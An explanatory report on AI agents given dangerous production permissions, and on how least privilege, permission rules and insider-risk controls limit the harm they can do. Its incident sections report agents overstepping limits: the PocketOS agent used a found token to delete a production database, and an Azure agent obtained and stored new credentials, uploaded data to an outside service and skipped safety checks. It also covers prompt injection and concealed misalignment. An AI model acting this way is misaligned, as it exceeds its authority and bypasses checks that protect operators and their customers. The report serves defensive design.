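# AI agents in jobs that require dangerous permissions

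## Which jobs need dangerous permissions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or calling other software, and reading the result. Large companies now use agents to operate the computer systems behind their online services. These systems consist mostly of servers, which are computers that run continuously and answer requests from phones, browsers and other machines. A bank's app may depend on thousands of servers and on the databases that hold its customers' balances. Engineers call the live systems and data that customers depend on "production", to distinguish them from test copies.

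Most bank employees cannot change how the bank's production systems run. A few have write access, which is permission to create, change or delete things in a system. Site reliability engineers, security responders and database administrators have it because their job is to change important systems, often in a hurry. An agent cannot do one of these jobs without the same access, so protection against serious harm has to come from the model's own reliability, a check on what it does, a division of the work, or some way to limit and undo the damage.

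### The site reliability engineer

A site reliability engineer keeps an online service running. On quiet days, the engineer writes automation and plans capacity. On other days, the engineer is on call, and an alert can come at any hour. Cloud Marathoner's Journey's *Calling SRE Agents for the Rescue!* (2026), a practitioner's introduction for beginners, opens with a night on call. An application starts returning errors to its users at 3:00 a.m. The engineer logs in, checks monitoring charts, logs, recent deployments and chat history, and finds the cause forty minutes later. A team may receive hundreds of alerts in a day, sometimes more than a thousand.

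Finding the cause takes only read access, but ending the outage usually takes more. The engineer may restart a program or a machine, undo a recent change by restoring the previous version of the software, or reroute requests to healthy servers. One form of rerouting, which Google's engineers call "draining a cell", removes a group of servers from the load balancer, the system that spreads incoming requests across machines. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google uses AI in this work, points out that the same command is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional traffic peak. During a peak, the remaining servers may have no room for the extra load.

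Rolling back carries a similar risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, returning to the last good version can also remove security patches added since.

A well-known accident of this kind, which did not involve AI, happened at Amazon's S3 storage service on the morning of 28 February 2017, while engineers were investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a small number of servers. They entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended, disrupting S3 across the company's Northern Virginia region.

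### The security responder

Security responders look for intruders in an organisation's systems and remove them. They start the day with a queue of alerts, such as a login from an odd country, a laptop contacting a suspicious address, or a burst of file downloads at midnight. Most are false alarms. In *Don't Anoint the Agents*, Trent (2026), a commentator on AI in security, describes "alert queues that never empty" and says agents bring real relief because they can correlate signals from email, identity and cloud systems in seconds and draft the investigation.

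When an alert is genuine, the responder has to contain the intruder. That may mean isolating a machine from the network, disabling an account so that a stolen password stops working, or pushing a new rule to every device the organisation owns. The rule has to reach every device because an intruder who still has access to one laptop is still inside, but that also means a bad rule affects every device at once.

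Remote wipe is the clearest example of a dangerous permission that a job requires. IT departments use Microsoft Intune to manage company laptops and phones, and the security company SOCRadar notes that they ordinarily use it to erase devices that have been lost or compromised. On 11 March 2026, attackers reportedly used the same command against Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment. They had first taken over one administrator account and used it to create another with wider powers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the attack, reported that they appeared to have issued the wipe command to all connected devices. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* repeats a figure from the news site BleepingComputer of nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

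The case shows how much damage this permission allows, but it is not evidence about how agents behave, because the attackers were human outsiders with stolen access. Ordinary defences did little because many laptop security tools watch for malicious software, and SOCRadar observes that they may offer little protection against a wipe order from the organisation's own management system.

### The database administrator

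A database stores an organisation's records in tables, with one row for each customer, order or payment. The database administrator keeps it fast, available and recoverable. *SuperDRI*, a paper by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues on a troubleshooting agent at Microsoft, describes how on-call engineers for a large cloud database service deal with failed queries, degraded connections and workspaces that will not start. The engineers run diagnostic queries against several stores of monitoring data and coordinate with other teams until they find the cause.

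The rest of the job changes the data or its structure. Administrators alter tables when an application needs a new column, delete rows that the organisation no longer needs or may no longer keep, and restore copies from backup after a failure. A small change in what the administrator types can make any of these tasks go badly wrong. In SQL, the language of most such databases, a one-line command deletes every row that meets a condition, but without the condition it deletes every row in the table. Restoring last night's copy repairs a corrupted database, but if the administrator restores it over a healthy database, today's orders are erased.

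A database migration, a script that changes the structure of tables, is the clearest example of the problem. Developers often run migrations against test copies, which they can throw away if a migration fails. The same script can block customers or destroy a column of their data if it runs against production. The only difference may be the setting that names the database to connect to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, reports that an internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes attempted migrations against a production database.

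### Least privilege and the necessary permission

The standard way to limit dangerous access is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that summarises logs, for example, should not be able to delete them. Just-in-time access is stricter, because the system grants a permission for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. Both measures reduce the blast radius, the set of systems and data that one wrong action can harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if an agent runs on its developer's standing credentials, "a single errant prompt" could bring down Google's global serving infrastructure.

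Least privilege removes the permissions that a task does not need, so it cannot reduce the risk from those the task does need. A permission rule specifies who may run which operation on which system. In the drained cell example, a rule that lets the agent drain the cell on the night when draining would fix the problem also lets it drain the cell at the regional peak. Without that permission, the agent cannot fix the problem.

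A finer rule can help, such as one that allows draining only when the other servers have room. Google checks spare capacity before a drain. But somebody has to foresee each condition and find a reliable way to measure it. Some conditions also concern the agent's grounds for acting, which no list of operations and systems can express.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does reliability work on the company's cloud. Its engineers had told it to shut down certain virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware, but only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a remembered case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. The engineers described this as "Right authority, wrong action." The agent had not stolen anything or bypassed any access rule.

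From this they concluded that whether an action is routine or catastrophic depends on three things: the operation, the target, and the evidence behind the decision. Permissions handle the operation and the target fairly well but barely account for the evidence, which was the problem with the virtual machine. Microsoft now calls restriction "only half the answer" and has rebuilt its agent around controls the agent cannot reach.

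### Why an agent might do harm

Misused permissions need a cause, and Anthropic distinguishes four.

An overeager action is a step meant to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a command to release new software failed a preliminary safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Such behaviour is hard to spot because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and reads like competent problem-solving.

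Agents make honest mistakes when they misjudge what their actions will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource or somebody else's branch as their own. These mistakes are sometimes hard to distinguish from overeagerness. When a user said "cancel my job" and an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, it wrongly assumed it knew which job the user meant, and it also acted without asking. The shutdown at Microsoft is just as hard to classify.

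An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. This is called prompt injection. It is hard to deal with in the three jobs above because much of the work is reading untrusted material. A security responder's agent has to open suspicious emails, and a reliability agent searches logs that an attacker may be able to write to.

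The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which usually means one that pursues a goal of its own. As of March 2026, Anthropic said it had not seen this in practice, though it had specific examples of overeager actions and honest mistakes from internal testing. This is useful evidence about what goes wrong most often, but weaker evidence that misalignment is absent, because an incident log contains only what somebody noticed, and a model that hid its aims would be the least likely to appear in one.

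Microsoft says a hallucinated command and an injected one "are the same command" by the time they run, so the cause makes no difference to the damage. The cause does matter a good deal when choosing a safeguard, and discussing that choice requires three terms.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Better alignment should reduce overeager actions as well as deliberate sabotage. It helps less with honest mistakes, because a well-meaning agent connected to the wrong database will still run the migration.

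Monitoring means having a person or another program inspect what the agent does. A blocking check must pass before an action runs. After-the-fact review inspects actions that have already run, so it can't prevent an agent from wiping a laptop.

Task decomposition splits a job into parts and gives them to separate agents, people or fixed programs with different permissions. One agent might diagnose a fault without being able to change anything, while a simple program carries out the repair. Some part of the system must still hold the necessary permission, but it need not be the part that reads untrusted text.

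### How much write access agents already hold

Agents already work on production systems at very large scale, but it is much harder to establish how often they change those systems without a person's approval.

Microsoft has published the largest numbers. When it released Azure SRE Agent for general sale in March 2026, it reported that more than 1,300 agents were working on its own services and that over 35,000 incidents had been "mitigated". Elsewhere it described 35,000 incidents over nine months as "handled autonomously", which is a stronger claim. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the count had reached 1.5 million incidents across more than 3,000 internal services, with up to half resolved without human intervention. Part of this fortyfold rise probably comes from a change in what Microsoft counts, since the later figure covers every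 incident the agents processed.

These figures seem to conflict with the rule Microsoft's own engineers give for production, which lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for every change, and blocks all deletions. Both could be true, because many incidents end without any change when the alert was a duplicate or the fault cleared by itself. The engineers also describe an unfinished system that scores each proposed action and lets low-risk ones through. Either way, "resolved autonomously" is a poor measure of unsupervised write access. Outside Microsoft, customers set each new agent to either "Review" or "Autonomous", according to the blog post *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026).

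Google's AI Operator responds first to production alerts and has run on thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it needs a human engineer's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents, under a scale of autonomy levels that Google uses for such agents. They do not say how many incidents count as minor. Permissions look tighter in database work, at least in the one system described here. The agent that Zhu and colleagues built is in production at Microsoft, but it runs only read-only queries.

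A survey of organisations in general, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), found that 70% let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% could audit every action an agent took. If both percentages refer to the same organisations, at least a fifth let agents act without approval and cannot fully trace what they did. The actions taken without sign-off may not be as serious as draining a cell. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in December that most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions.

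Wheatley adds that many users resent that review because an agent that keeps waiting for a person defeats the purpose of automation. Microsoft's engineers make the same complaint about their own approval rule, under which a human is still operating the system "one click at a time". Amazon's cloud business now has a product for this problem, AWS Greenlight, which turns a customer's rules for an agent into constraints and verifies by mathematical proof that the agent will stay within them. Someone still has to write the rules, and a rule that permits draining a cell without mentioning the regional peak would also permit it during the peak.

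## How much safety can narrower permissions still buy?

Narrower permissions can still prevent much harm, because many agents hold access that their tasks never need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whatever the task. A developer can write an access policy for conventional software, but the only person available to write one for an agent is often its user, who types a request in ordinary language and may know little about security.

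Agents also tend to use access they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examined how often they pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). The researchers tried instructing agents to prefer the weaker tool and proposed training them to treat the stronger one as a last resort. Removing the stronger tool is simpler and works regardless of which tool the agent would have chosen.

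### How to narrow an agent's access

Narrowing an agent's permissions usually starts with giving it its own account. An agent that borrows an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can, and its actions appear in the logs as the engineer's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government agencies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys.

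Microsoft creates an identity for each Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it groups of resources. The customer also chooses between a "Reader" level for diagnosis and a "Privileged" level for making changes. The Reader level is not strictly read-only, because it still lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription.

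Just-in-time access shortens the time an agent holds a dangerous permission. For example, if an agent with Azure's Reader role tries to restart a service under its own identity, Azure denies the request, and the agent asks an administrator to lend it their rights. If the administrator agrees, the agent can use those rights throughout that investigation but not in any other task. An attacker who hijacks the agent after the investigation ends gets little more than read access.

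The weak point of narrower permissions is that users must decide whether to grant them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions.

Another approach is to derive the permissions from the task, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends. An agent told to fix a failing test would not get write access to the system that builds and releases the software. But a program has to interpret the task description, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.

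An agent can also use a credential without holding it. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to act, and anyone who copies it can usually use it. Microsoft runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine whose outbound traffic all passes through a proxy. When a program in the sandbox requests a credential, it receives only a placeholder. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to the current command, that the request is going to the authorised destination, that the operation matches what the system approved, and that nobody has used the placeholder before. If every check passes, the proxy attaches a real, short-lived credential to the outgoing request. An attacker gains nothing by stealing a placeholder, and one issued for uploading code to one repository will not work on another.

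The remaining measure is to limit which operations an agent may perform and on which targets. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Installing a patch does not require deleting logs, so a narrower permission would prevent the deletion without affecting the job.

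*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes even finer limits, which restrict the arguments of a command, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. But these rules have to cover every way to produce the same effect. Microsoft found that an agent could sometimes perform an action blocked in one tool through another channel.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 because an AI agent found a token with far too much access. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token,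 found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such confessions are generated text and do not show that the agent understood its actions, so this one is weak evidence about the cause. Railway confirms which command the agent ran and how it got the token.

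Reports conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back, mainly because they date from different days. Crane's post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, said that the company had restored a three-month-old backup and that Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), states that the customer is running again with all its data. The delete command had made the newer backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, but Railway kept separate copies off-site. The harm was therefore several days of disruption rather than permanent loss of the database.

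Tighter permissions of the right kind would have prevented this, because repairing a test environment did not require permission to delete a production volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available.

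Railway's *Public API* supports part of each account. A customer can restrict a token to one workspace or one environment, but the documentation describes no way to restrict these tokens by operation. A token for managing the domains of live services would presumably need access to production, and a Railway user, 0xsikipon, reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that even a token restricted to one environment can delete volumes. Restricting the token by environment might therefore not have protected the database.

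Restricting the token to certain operations would have prevented the deletion. DigitalOcean, another cloud host, already offers tokens limited to a particular type of resource and action (*Scopes for API Tokens*). Keeping the token where the agent could not read it would also have worked. Railway has since added a delay before deletions of this kind take effect.

### The Kiro outage

The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to judge because the accounts disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system customers use to track their spending.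 According to the newspaper, Amazon treated such tools as extensions of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

Amazon rejected this account in February 2026. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The event affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it. Amazon called it brief but didn't give a duration. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

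The argument resumed in March, after further outages. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The removal gives some reason to be sceptical of Amazon's general reassurances, but it does not establish what happened in December.

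The Financial Times and Amazon nearly agree about the agent's permissions. The newspaper says the agent had its operator's full access, and Amazon says that access was broader than it should have been. If Amazon is right, a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage, and the incident supports narrowing permissions. But it is unclear whether the engineers' task required permission to delete that environment. If it did, a narrower role would also have blocked the work. Amazon's added safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which involves a second person but leaves the permission in place.

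### Four failures at Microsoft

Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, describes four failures of the Azure SRE Agent. None involved an attacker.

In an early test, the agent was preparing a code change when its token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, expired. It read the source code of the system that controlled it, worked out how that system obtained tokens, and prompted a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use. Another time, an alert included a screenshot and the agent had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the picture. This was a test image, but the same behaviour could have sent customer data to an unknown company.

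Narrower access works well against an agent logging in on its own initiative or contacting arbitrary websites. Microsoft moved the controlling system out of the agent's reach, stopped giving the sandbox real credentials, and blocked all outbound connections except approved ones. The agent can still do reliability work under these limits.

In a subtler case, the agent found a credential in a customer's code repository while investigating a problem, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. The agent had a good reason to read the repository, so removing read access would have ended the investigation. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. This narrows the agent's access while letting it read everything else, but the filter can only remove secrets it recognises.

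None of these measures would have stopped the agent from wrongly shutting down the virtual machine after its logging service failed partway through the safety checks. Even a just-in-time grant for the task would have included the right to shut the machine down. Removing the right to shut down machines would have prevented the mistake, but then the agent couldn't have done its job.

Human approval might have stopped the shutdown. Microsoft says it went through a path its approval policy did not cover. If the policy had covered that path, a person would have had to approve the shutdown, but they would still have needed to notice that some of the checks were missing.

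### A worked example

The limits of narrowing are easier to see when the designer can choose every permission. Suppose a retailer has ten million customer records, and an agent has to delete those older than seven years under company policy. About 600,000 are that old, but the retailer must keep 900 of them as evidence in a lawsuit. The numbers are invented, but the controls are ordinary.

An agent running under the database administrator's account could delete any table and perhaps the backups too. The retailer therefore gives it a separate identity that can only read and delete rows in the customer table. Payroll and the product catalogue are now safe, but all ten million customer records are still at risk, because the agent may send a delete command without the date condition. That command could also delete rows in other tables, since many databases can be set to delete a customer's orders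 automatically along with the customer.

A date filter can narrow the permission further. Many databases can restrict an account to rows that meet a condition, whatever command the account sends. If the agent leaves out the date, the database deletes only records older than seven years, and the number at risk falls to 600,000. The agent must not be able to edit the dates, or it could make any record eligible for deletion. The designer also has to choose the right date, because a filter based on when the customer opened an account would expose the records of somebody who joined eight years ago and bought a coat yesterday. Even with the right date, the filter doesn't protect the 900 records in the lawsuit.

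The retailer then limits the agent to deleting 5,000 rows a night. The limit has to apply to the whole night, because an agent could get around a limit on each command by repeating the command. If something goes wrong, the agent can delete at most 5,000 records before staff arrive in the morning. The limit slows the work, so clearing the backlog will take 120 nights. The agent could still delete all 900 protected records in one night.

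The last step is to limit the permission to a time window. The system grants the right to delete at 2 a.m. and withdraws it at 3 a.m., so an attacker who hijacks the agent at noon cannot delete anything. During the permitted hour, though, the agent can still delete 5,000 records it should have kept, and it can do the same the next night if nobody notices.

These limits reduce the worst loss in a single night from ten million records to 5,000 without any improvement in the model, which is a strong argument for using them. But they don't protect the 900 records in the lawsuit, because deleting one of those is the same operation on the same table, in the same age range and at the same hour, as a deletion the policy requires.

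### Why permissions alone cannot suffice

The example illustrates a general argument with three premises:

1. A permission rule decides whether to allow an action from a fixed list of facts, such as the identity making the request, the operation and the target.
2. In some jobs, an action the task requires and an action that would cause serious harm are the same in all those facts.
3. A rule applied to the same facts always gives the same answer.

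If the required action and the harmful one have the same list of facts, the rule must either allow both or refuse both. In symbols, let *f(a)* be the list of facts about action *a*, and let the rule be a function *r* of that list. If *f(a)* = *f(b)*, then *r(f(a))* = *r(f(b))*, even if *a* is the required action and *b* is the harmful one.

Allowing both leaves the harm possible, while refusing both stops the agent from doing the job. Some authorities would accept the second outcome. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the work of site reliability engineers, security responders and database administrators.

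The argument depends mostly on the second premise, since the first describes what a permission rule is and the third is true of any fixed rule. The shutdown at Microsoft and the records in the lawsuit both support the second premise. But that premise is only that such cases exist, and PocketOS was not one of them. If an organisation has not yet narrowed its agents' permissions, most of its risk may come from access the agents don't need.

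*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can judge an action's safety from the command alone, whereas a reader can judge whether text is harmful just by reading it. An action's safety also depends on what authority the user granted and on whether the action reflects the user's intention or an instruction planted by somebody else. Microsoft's engineers would add the evidence behind the decision, although one could also treat the five safety checks as a condition of the authority itself.

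According to *Right-to-Act* (2026), authorisation systems determine whether somebody may perform a class of operations, but an authorised party may still attempt a particular action that should not go ahead.

### Can the rules take context into account?

By contrast, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that stopping agents from doing things they should not is a matter of authorisation rather than alignment, and proposes authorising each action individually before it runs. This suggests one reply to the argument above, which is that if a rule cannot distinguish two actions, the designer can add more facts for it to check until it can.

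A rule could require a recorded pass from each of the five safety checks before the virtual machine is shut down. When the logging service failed, the remaining passes would have been missing, so the rule would have blocked the shutdown. The retailer could keep a table of records needed in lawsuits and block the purge from deleting anything listed there. Both rules would work, so the argument applies only to permission rules that ignore the relevant context, and a good designer can often write rules that account for it.

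Such a rule has to require every condition separately. *Right-to-Act* proves that a system cannot guarantee that each required condition holds if it combines them into one score, where strength on one can make up for failure on another. Three completed checks and a close match to an earlier safe shutdown might produce a good score even though the agent should have stopped.

The facts must also come from a source that the agent cannot alter. If the agent reports that all five checks passed, a hallucinated report is enough to get the shutdown approved. And somebody has to enter the facts where the rule can use them. If the retailer's lawyer announces a new lawsuit by email at 5 p.m. and nobody updates the table, the rule will allow the agent to delete the evidence at 2 a.m.

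More conditions also mean more refusals of legitimate work. During an outage, the fault the agent is trying to repair may also have taken down the logging service, and a rule that requires fresh logs will then block the repair. *Ajar* (2026) tests five defences on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks for agents. It measures how much unnecessary access each defence leaves open, weighted by the harm that access could do, and what share of necessary actions each defence allows. The defence that refused the most necessary actions was also among the tightest. But two defences that left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so an organisation does not always have to give up usefulness to get tighter access.

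When nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, a designer may ask another model to judge the context. This can help with a lawyer's email, which a fixed rule cannot interpret, but the model's judgement may be wrong. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested several guardrails meant to detect when outside text has led an agent to take an action its user did not authorise. At one setting, a detector based on Google's Gemma model flagged none of 96 harmless cases but missed 30 of 48 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 62.5%. Settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged more harmless ones. *Ajar* found that a defence could leave different amounts of access open in two runs on identical input, whereas a permission rule gives the same answer every time. Using a model to judge context is a form of monitoring, and its value depends on how often the model is wrong.

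## How do organisations guard against trusted people with the same access?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access does harm with it, on purpose or by accident. Organisations faced this risk from people long before they had AI agents.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insider risk since 2001. In the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) recommend 22 practices based on more than 3,000 of the institute's cases. They assume that no organisation has the resources to prevent every incident, so each must decide which assets to protect first and which losses it could survive.

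### Why administrators are hard to supervise

Administrators control the computer systems that most other employees work in, including the parts that record what people do. Gardner and colleagues point out that administrators can log in as other users, edit log files and falsify monitoring reports. They often approve changes as well, so the person who wants to make a harmful change may also be the one who approves it.

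In the institute's research, most insiders who committed sabotage held technical jobs, as did more than half of those who stole confidential information. These figures cover only people who did harm, so they don't measure the share of administrators who ever do, which could be very small.

Some insiders had access they did not need. One employer gave an investment trader access to the source code of its trading system because he had a degree in computer science. He built a hidden way in and used it to conceal nearly $700 million of trading losses over several years. Least privilege would have kept him out of the code, since a trader does not need to edit the software. It helps much less against an administrator whose job is to change the software, and most of the practices below are for insiders who need their access.

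### Dividing authority

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one party controls all of it. A bank may require two officials to sign a large cheque. In software, one person writes a change, another reviews it and a third tests it. Gardner and colleagues also want one person to make backups and another to restore them, a division they say organisations often overlook. Someone who controls both can destroy the live data and leave no good copy.

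The two-person rule is stricter because it requires two people to take part in any critical action. Gardner and colleagues recommend it for any action that can alter a production system, which, taken literally, would include restarting a server at 3 a.m.

The division has to be built into the software, because staff can easily get round a written policy. The division also costs money, because it requires at least two administrators. In several of the institute's cases, the company had only one. Morale also suffers if administrators conclude that their employer does not trust them.

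One of the cases shows what can happen without a second person. An administrator worked for a prescription benefit management company that had recently separated from its parent, and staff were emailing each other about layoffs they expected among the administrators. She feared for her job and planted a logic bomb, code that waits for a date or event and then does damage. She altered existing code on the company's servers and added some of her own.

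She kept her job through the layoffs but left the logic bomb in place. It failed to go off on the day she had chosen, so she corrected the error. Another administrator found the code while investigating a system fault, and security staff disabled it after it had existed for 14 months. It would have destroyed information on more than 70 servers, including a database of dangerous drug interactions for individual patients. A court sentenced her to 30 months in prison and ordered her to pay more than $75,000.

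The company was lucky twice, first with her programming mistake and then with her colleague's discovery. Narrower permissions would probably not have helped, because maintaining servers involves changing the code on them. A compulsory review of each change would have given the company a much better chance if the reviewer read the code closely enough to see what it would do, but someone who approves maintenance scripts all day may not read them that closely.

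### Logs and baselines

Reviewing every action in advance is slow, so organisations also record actions and inspect the records afterwards. An administrator who can edit these records could hide their own actions, so Gardner and colleagues insist that administrators have no control over the auditing of their own work. For example, each server can send a copy of its log directly to a system that someone else runs.

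A company with a single administrator can still give the logs to a manager or an outside reviewer. This is cheaper than hiring a second administrator, though a manager without technical training might not recognise a destructive command.

Logs are more useful in combination. If an account is in use at an office desk while door records show that its owner is out of the building, somebody else is probably using it. Neither record would raise suspicion alone. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems and looks for such combinations.

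In one case, an employee switched off her organisation's antivirus program, installed malicious software, used it to get into her supervisor's computer and planted a logic bomb on a critical server. The organisation treated these as isolated events and responded to none of them. Gardner and colleagues argue that a security information and event management (SIEM) system would have connected them and raised an urgent alert. That seems plausible, although the right four events are easier to pick out in hindsight. They acknowledge that such systems produce false alarms and need tuning.

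A baseline is a record of normal behaviour that a program can compare with what somebody does today. It might cover which files a person opens and when, and which machines their computer contacts. If the recording period is too short, the baseline misses ordinary busy spells, but a period that is too long is more likely to include misconduct and count it as normal.

A senior analyst at a financial institution came into the office every Sunday and copied the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants to a USB drive. The institution had disabled USB drives on nearly all its computers, but he found the one it had missed. Over two years he took more than two million records, which he and an accomplice sold for $500 per batch of 20,000. At least 19,000 applicants became victims of identity theft.

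His employer had noticed the Sunday visits and attributed them to hard work. A program that compared him with his own past might not have flagged his Sunday downloads after a few months, because by then they were normal for him. Comparing him with other analysts would have worked better, and Gardner and colleagues recommend comparing people who do the same job.

Even that comparison is less reliable for jobs that need dangerous permissions, because an on-call engineer may have good reason to log in at 3 a.m. and change a server they have never touched before. The institute has also found that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving. When somebody resigns, it advises the security team to review at least the previous 90 days of that person's activity and to watch them more closely from then on.

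### Hiring and dismissal

Vetting comes before any of these controls. The fourth of the 22 practices is to watch for suspicious or disruptive behaviour, starting with the hiring process. Gardner and colleagues also suggest giving insider-risk investigators access to background checks as context for the logs.

When somebody leaves, the organisation has to find and close every way they could get back in. This means disabling their own account, recovering their equipment, changing the password of every shared account they used, shutting off remote access and ending any open connections. One company dismissed a software contractor for poor performance but did not change the password of a shared account. He used it to get into 24 of the company's user accounts. At another company, an IT administrator facing dismissal created a second account before his employer revoked the first, and later used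 the second to delete two customers' data.

A recent American case involved both hiring and dismissal. In 2015 the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy to access a government computer without authorisation, and went to prison. By 2024 both were working for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted some of their databases. TechSpot identifies the contractor as Opexus. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion of U.S. Government Databases*, the company discovered Sohaib's conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

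The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the next hour. At about 4:50 p.m. the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and his connection to its network. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed. Muneeb still had access and told his brother so. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of a government agency's database and deleted it. Two minutes later he deleted a production database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, roughly one every 35 seconds.

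The brothers did not always know the commands they needed, so they used an AI tool. At 4:59 Muneeb asked it how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. He evidently failed to remove every trace, since prosecutors could reconstruct much of what he did.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and two other offences.

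The company's treatment of Sohaib suggests that removing access promptly works, because he had the same motive as his brother Muneeb but did no damage. If the company had cut off Muneeb at the same time, it would probably have kept its databases. He acted so quickly that a review of his actions could have saved them only by interrupting him.

Removing access promptly would not have prevented an earlier episode. More than two weeks before the meeting, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib, who was still an employee with working access, looked it up with a database query, and it was then used to break into the person's email. Checking the brothers' criminal records before hiring them might have prevented both episodes.

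### The matching federal controls

Gardner and colleagues match their practices to controls in a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Each control has a code, and some have numbered enhancements, so AC-3(2) is the second enhancement of the third access control. These are the ones closest to the practices above:

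| Practice | NIST control | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorised people approve certain commands before they run |
| Separation of duties | AC-5 | No user has enough authority to commit fraud without an accomplice |
| Least privilege | AC-6 | Each user has only the access their work needs |
| Protected logs | AU-9(5) | Two people approve the moving or deletion of certain audit records |
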